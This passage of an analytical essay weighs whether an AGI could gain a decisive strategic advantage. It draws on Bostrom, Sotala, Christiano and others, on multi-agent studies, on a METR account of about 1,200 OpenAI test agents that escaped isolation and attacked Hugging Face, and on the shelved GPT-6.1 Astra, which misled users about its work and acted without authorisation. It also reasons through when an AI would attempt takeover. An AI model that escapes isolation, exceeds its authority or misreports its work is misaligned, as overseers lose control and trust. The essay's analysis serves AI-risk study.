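Copies of an AI might also avoid conflicts of interest. Sotala suggests that designers could build minds without self-interest, so that copies with the same goals would cooperate perfectly without enforcement. Copies would misunderstand one another less often, since they would connect each word with the same concept.

The commenter V_V doubted that copying a mind would produce a united group. The discussion was about a person who uploads himself and runs thousands of copies to take over the world. V_V argued that the copies would soon diverge on their separate machines and become more like identical twins than one person. Even a single person finds it hard to cooperate with his future self, for example when he puts off a tedious job. V_V concluded that coordinating thousands of copies would be only slightly easier than coordinating thousands of strangers.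 The commenter who proposed the scheme replied that an adult who already had a plan would probably not change his goals much after copying himself.

Whether copies with the same goals come into conflict depends on what those goals refer to. Copies that all want to cure malaria want the same result, but copies that each want to survive, or to finish their own assignment, can come into conflict even if their goals never change. Uploaded humans would still want to survive, so V_V's objection is strong in their case. It is weaker for an AI if its designers know how to reliably give every copy one shared goal.

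### Groups of AI agents in controlled tests

Agents with a shared goal can still work badly together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and groups had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. The researchers tried four kinds of group:

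- *Independent*: the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without checking them.
- *Centralised*: a coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results.
- *Decentralised*: every agent can exchange messages with every other.
- *Hybrid*: a coordinator directs the work, but agents can also send some messages directly.

The table gives the best and worst changes that the researchers reported for each type of task, relative to a single agent's success rate.

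| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best result for a group | Worst result for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
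| Planning in a Minecraft setting | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all tasks and kinds of group, the average change was −0.3 per cent. Groups did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. Planning tasks, by contrast, consist of steps that depend on one another. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

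Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to do more harm than good once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, though office tasks were a partial exception. If this holds, better models will gain less from working in groups, at least on tasks that a single agent can already do.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about an AGI. Each group shared a fixed computing budget, so its members had fewer steps each, while an AGI with plenty of hardware could give every copy a full budget. The study also used only 20 problems per test for software and command-line work, so the small differences there may be due to chance.

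*CooperBench* (2026) similarly found that programming agents that divided two related tasks between them succeeded about 30 per cent less often, on average, than a single agent that did both. Cemri and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, identified 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. These failures come from unclear instructions, agents working at cross purposes or poor checking of results. Managers of human teams would recognise all of them, and none requires selfish members. Giving copies the same goal would solve Olson's problem but would not remove these failures.

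### What 1,200 agents did together

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents formed without anyone intending it. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, and about 1,200 that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model. But each agent had its own task and could lose by helping the others.

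Many helped anyway, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group information. The agents also divided up the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. METR believes the group reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have.

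The group also changed its own procedures quickly. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and within a day others were copying it. Agents also adopted rules for claiming ownership of shared work and vetoing one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using digital signatures to prove their identity.

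These rules often failed, much as they do in companies. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to leave it alone. Some agents also put their own interests first. One promised to sacrifice its own chance of success, then tried to delay for two hours. It seems to have given in after another agent told it the result would "save hundreds". Another cancelled its experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others.

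METR is unsure how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, and the agents hadn't achieved their main aim by the end of the period METR studied. The records were too long for people to read in full, so METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents cooperated far more than V_V's argument would suggest, but the incident doesn't show that being copies was the reason. METR found that they had a general inclination to help their "peers", which agents built on different models might share. Testing whether being copies mattered would require a comparable group of agents running on unrelated models.

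## Whether the differences add up to a decisive advantage

The agents that attacked Hugging Face targeted a single company. The fourth premise of the argument is the much stronger claim that an AGI's lead would let it prevail against everyone who opposed it, including governments with armies and companies with their own AI. As Danaher pointed out in his IEET essay, only advantages of the right kind would support that claim.

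### What Bostrom's threshold requires

In Bostrom's account, a project with a decisive strategic advantage is far ahead of its rivals in capability, can act before they catch up, and can turn its capability into power over the physical world.

In Bostrom's historical examples, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leading technology project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom thought such a lead could be decisive in AI if capabilities grew fast enough, though it would shrink if ideas spread between projects or a government seized the leading project's gains.

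A three-month lead could be a slight advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how fast capability grows, which nobody can yet predict with confidence. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times.

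Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's discussion, argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group that keeps an invention to itself does later research more slowly than the rest of the world, and can usually earn more by selling it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends 100 billion dollars a year, as the largest technology companies now do, would need a 100-fold increase.

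A commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that a project could succeed without outproducing the whole world, by overpowering only the part that mattered, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or by stealing what others produced. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to someone with an army than to seize everyone else's. He allowed for one exception, a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research abruptly became most of what counted, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then hold 90 per cent.

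Small groups have occasionally defeated very large ones. Another commenter, JoshuaFox, gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that the Spaniards brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and that many local rebels fought on their side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, replied that an AGI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans. The conquests suggest that a small force can win by exploiting divisions among its opponents. They are weaker evidence for the power of technology, since the Spaniards might have lost without the epidemics and the allies.

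Grace adds that an AI could do more valuable work than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because it might not act as one party. If a thousand companies rent the same model, its copies work for a thousand employers with competing aims. The copies would have to coordinate against those employers to act as one party, and groups of agents have so far had mixed success at coordinating.

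### Turning capability into physical power

Bostrom listed six skills that could help an AGI gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Several of these work through people and machines that already exist. For example, an AGI with money can hire a laboratory, and one that breaks into a factory's control system can stop the machines. Inventing a new weapon would usually require experiments, which take time however intelligent the experimenter is.

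Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled how much intelligence helps when experiments are slow. An agent in the model repeatedly chooses a hypothesis and tests it. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it goes straight to the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random, and a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful. An agent with intelligence β₁ then makes progress faster than one with β₂ by a factor of

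(β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r)

If β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.1 and one hypothesis in ten is useful, the factor is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. The factor can't exceed 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, however rare useful hypotheses are.

In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were quick, and 902 when each test lasted 100 times as long. When tests were quick but agents had to wait for authorisation at certain steps, the highly intelligent agent's lead over an ordinary one fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

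The benefit of intelligence is capped in Luuk's model largely because intelligence there affects only which hypothesis an agent tests next. A real AGI might also design one experiment that settles ten questions, run a hundred experiments at once, or find the answer in published data. The model's delay for each test is more realistic, because bacteria need time to grow and concrete needs time to set. Luuk accepts that purely digital work largely avoids this delay.

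Luuk also lists conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe: a superintelligent agent exists, it has the necessary knowledge or can get it quickly, it quickly turns that knowledge into control, and it misuses its power at once. These conditions are not necessary, so ruling one out would rule out only this way of causing a catastrophe. An AGI could also cause one slowly, or with dangerous equipment that somebody had already put under its control.

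### An advantage large enough for catastrophe

An AI could do terrible damage without being able to rule afterwards. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler might have to withstand every present and future attack.

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) therefore proposed a lower threshold than a decisive one: a *major strategic advantage*, meaning a level of technological and other advantages large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill at least ten million people. A virus, which has no intelligence, has already caused that many deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess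 deaths in 2020 and 2021.

An AI could reach this threshold without being superhuman in every field. Sotala calls the abilities that matter *crucial capabilities* and discusses three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good an AI would have to be at any of them depends on the defences it faces. A pathogen that would kill millions in a world without vaccines might do much less harm if laboratories could produce a vaccine in weeks. Access can also substitute for ability, since a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a large nuclear arsenal.

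Sotala argues that competition between AIs could make one act before it was sure of winning. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over today. In a year its chance would be 40 per cent, but only if no rival had acted first, and it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that one will. If it waits, its chance is 0.1 × 40 per cent, or 4 per cent, so it does better to try now. It would most likely fail, perhaps after killing a great many people. Competition in this case makes a catastrophe more likely, even though it also makes it harder for any one AI to dominate.

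An AI might gain a decisive advantage without seizing power, and it wouldn't have to modify itself to do so. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways in which AIs might gain such an advantage, one of them gradual. As AIs do a larger share of the economy's work, people have more reason to develop them further and to let them make more decisions. In one of Sotala's later examples, a corporation follows its strategy AI's advice so consistently that the AI is in control, although officially it only gives advice.

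### Taking the abilities away one at a time

Comparing three hypothetical AGIs can show which abilities matter most. All three start out as good as a strong human professional in most fields and work ten times as fast, but each lacks something that a digital mind could have.

In one hypothetical case, an AGI can copy itself, but nobody, including the AGI, can change its weights or build a successor. If it had the hardware for 10,000 copies, they would do the work of about 100,000 people. That is a larger workforce than most companies have, but UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in the world in 2018. The copies could learn by writing notes for one another, but they would all keep the same blind spots, so an opponent who fooled one copy could probably fool the rest the same way. Over time, people and other AIs would improve while this AGI's weights stayed the same.

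The AGI would still be dangerous because it could attack thousands of targets at once, and its opponents would have to find every copy, since one surviving copy with access to hardware could make more. Catastrophe is therefore a more plausible danger than lasting domination. Without the ban on successors, the AGI could design a better AI, and rapid improvement would again be a danger.

Another AGI can rewrite any part of itself but has no copies or backups. Thompson's evolved circuit was a little like this, since it depended on the peculiarities of one chip. The AGI would have to make every change to its only version. If each change had a 1 per cent chance of ruining it, its chance of surviving 100 changes would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With backups, it could recover from the same failures and would lose only time.

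The remaining danger in this case is runaway improvement. If the AGI found changes that were both safe and self-reinforcing, it could become far more capable than any rival. Its opponents could stop it by destroying one computer, if they knew where it was and realised in time that they had to. But they couldn't study a spare copy to find out how the AGI had changed.

The remaining AGI can add and remove skills but can't change its core weights. It could quickly become competent in any field for which someone had made a good module, though its general judgement would stay the same. It might also be bolder, because if its goals were in the fixed core, a new chemistry module wouldn't endanger them.

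This AGI could still acquire a crucial capability without being superintelligent if it obtained one excellent module for breaking into computers or designing pathogens. Its opponents could try to restrict such modules, but this would be difficult because adapters are such small files.

Copying and self-modification are much more useful together than apart, because a mind can test changes safely on copies and then give a successful change to every copy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, bases much of his concern about AI on this combination. He points out that thousands of copies of one network can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. People have to share knowledge through sentences, which he estimates carry about 100 bits each.

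A data-centre link can carry the 1.1 trillion bits in Llama 3.1 70B's weights within seconds, but at Zheng and Meister's rate for human behaviour, the same transfer would take about 3,500 years. The gap in knowledge shared is smaller than this suggests, because most of the bits in a set of weights would add nothing to what another copy already knows. The copies also have to exchange their changes often, before their weights drift too far apart to merge. AI companies already train models this way, with many identical copies working on different parts of the data.

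The effects of removing the other abilities are less predictable. An AGI that couldn't inspect its own computation could still improve by trial and error, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Losing the ability to design new chips would hardly matter in the first year. But an AGI that couldn't get more computers of any kind could run few copies, test few changes and train no large successor. So most of the danger in all three cases depends on access to hardware.

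### Developers can edit the model too

Developers can also save, copy, test and alter an AGI, so the abilities that seem to make it formidable may be used against it. They can put an exact copy in a thousand artificial situations and see what it does, whereas an AGI that wanted to manipulate an official could rehearse only with a simulated person. If the developers dislike what they see, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, train the AGI differently, or delete it.

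OpenAI used some of these powers in late September, when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, the model wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs on its own, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done and occasionally carried on without asking, even when using outside tools could be risky. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

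Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is the network before the further training that shapes how it behaves towards users. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problems and then reward the correct behaviour in training. An employer can discipline or retrain a worker who misreports what she has done, but can't return her to the start of her career and train her differently.

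By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's Russian-language article *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes it as the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. If the new model was built on the base that OpenAI had decided to keep, the company changed the behaviour in about two months while keeping the underlying capability.

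This control lasts only while developers hold all the copies. A company can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and anyone who has downloaded them can train away the restraints the company built in. Someone who steals the weights can do the same. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer the 140 gigabytes of Llama's weights in about 19 minutes. A leading company's models may be much larger, but even a file that takes a day to transfer is easier to move than a factory or an army.

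Developers also have to understand what they are editing. Rewarding a model for honest reports might make it honest, or might teach it to avoid the kinds of false report that the tests can detect. Interpretability methods can help tell these outcomes apart, but they reveal only part of a model's computation. Restoring an old checkpoint may not remove a fault, because the fault may have been present but unnoticed when the checkpoint was saved.

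AI companies' incentives matter too. Jain described safety as a trade-off, and a cautious model that keeps stopping to ask for permission is less useful to paying customers. OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is evidence that a company can hold back. But the model was still under OpenAI's control, and the company's own tests had found the fault. We can infer little from this decision about what would happen if a model passed the tests and later misbehaved on a million customers' computers.

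### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights had been about three months behind the best closed models on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The two estimates measure different gaps but cover some of the same models, because most of the leading Chinese models had downloadable weights.

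These leads are near the short end of Bostrom's historical range. If capability doubled every year, a seven-month lead would make the leader about 1.5 times as capable as its follower. If it doubled every month, the leader would be 128 times as capable. So if the leader's progress sped up before its followers' did, a lead that has been harmless so far could become decisive without getting any longer.

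The estimates may be too short because they compare released models, and a company may use a better one internally for months. A follower with an equally good model may also have far fewer computers to run it on. But followers can copy published ideas, hire the leader's staff or steal its weights, and they have more reason to do so as the lead becomes more valuable.

Even a long lead in a technology that seems decisive may go unused. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. In Grace's discussion, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in those years if it had used its bombs without moral restraint. Another commenter, Lumifer, doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, and early atomic bombs had to get past its air defences. Grace pointed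 out that even if the country could have done it, a small group of the people involved could hardly have done it alone. An AGI might have less trouble acting without other people's cooperation if its copies really shared one goal.

Short leads still leave people exposed to some dangers. If a closed model can help someone design a pathogen, and a downloadable model can do the same a few months later, many more people gain the means to cause a catastrophe, even though no single party gains lasting control over the world. When rivals catch up quickly, a decisive advantage is less likely, but a major one may be more likely. Defenders also get the newer tools, but they may need much longer to fix a hospital's computers or stockpile vaccines than an attacker needs to download a model.

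### Whether greater intelligence would win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that a superintelligent AI would win against humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can predict this outcome without predicting how it would happen, just as an amateur playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves it will make. They also cite the digital advantages of speed, copying and self-improvement. They illustrate the argument with a story in which an AI escapes its company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases a disease it designed.

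The chess comparison is persuasive about the value of skill, but chess players begin with equal pieces and see the whole board. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player. An AGI would begin with few resources of its own, and it couldn't see everything its opponents were doing. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their claim concerns an AI far beyond humans, whose ability might make up for a very poor start. Nobody has a good way to determine how far beyond humans it would have to be.

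In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that intelligence leads so directly to power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and note that knowledge and technology have made modern people far more powerful than their distant ancestors, who had almost the same brains. They argue that people will keep using new tools, including AI, so we learn little by comparing an AI with an unaided human mind. Benthall made a similar argument about organisations.

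They also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly, because organisations have to change how they work and tend to be careful where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at some tasks a takeover would require, such as predicting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. This forecast dates from early 2025, and further progress could prove it wrong.

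Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that every company will soon depend on AI. It offers less protection against an AI that breaks into systems, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital to approve its software. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, acted without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison also assumes that people's tools will keep working for them. That may not be true if people defend themselves with copies or close relatives of the attacking AI.

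### Whether its goals would conflict with human goals

The fifth premise is about what an AGI would do with its advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and that training rewards behaviour without determining the goals behind it. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugary food helped their ancestors survive. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy. An AI could similarly come to pursue something that accompanied good behaviour in training, then look for better ways to get it once it had more options. It could threaten people without hating them, because it might want the land, energy and materials that they also need.

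GPT-6.1 Astra gives this argument limited support. OpenAI presumably did not intend to train a model that misreported its work, so training can produce conduct that developers don't want, even when they are looking for it. But the model's unauthorised actions were attempts to finish tasks that users had given it. A model that cuts corners on an assignment is very different from one that pursues a lasting aim of its own across many conversations and copies.

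Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of fault would usually show up early. A company doesn't normally put a system in charge of something important until it has done well at less important work, and a system that misunderstood instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail long before then. Astra's cancellation fits their account well. Their argument is weaker if an AI understands its instructions perfectly but has different goals, since it might behave well in minor jobs to get a more important one.

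The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves the dispute open. It describes early signs of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, but concludes that systems at the time were not capable enough to do so. The experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was. The report came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, and developers have since replaced the systems it assessed.

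An AGI with no conflicting goals of its own could also give some people a decisive advantage over others. Grace distinguishes the many people who may work on an AI project from the smaller group that controls it. An obedient AGI would give its advantage to that group, whose members might want things that everyone else would resist.
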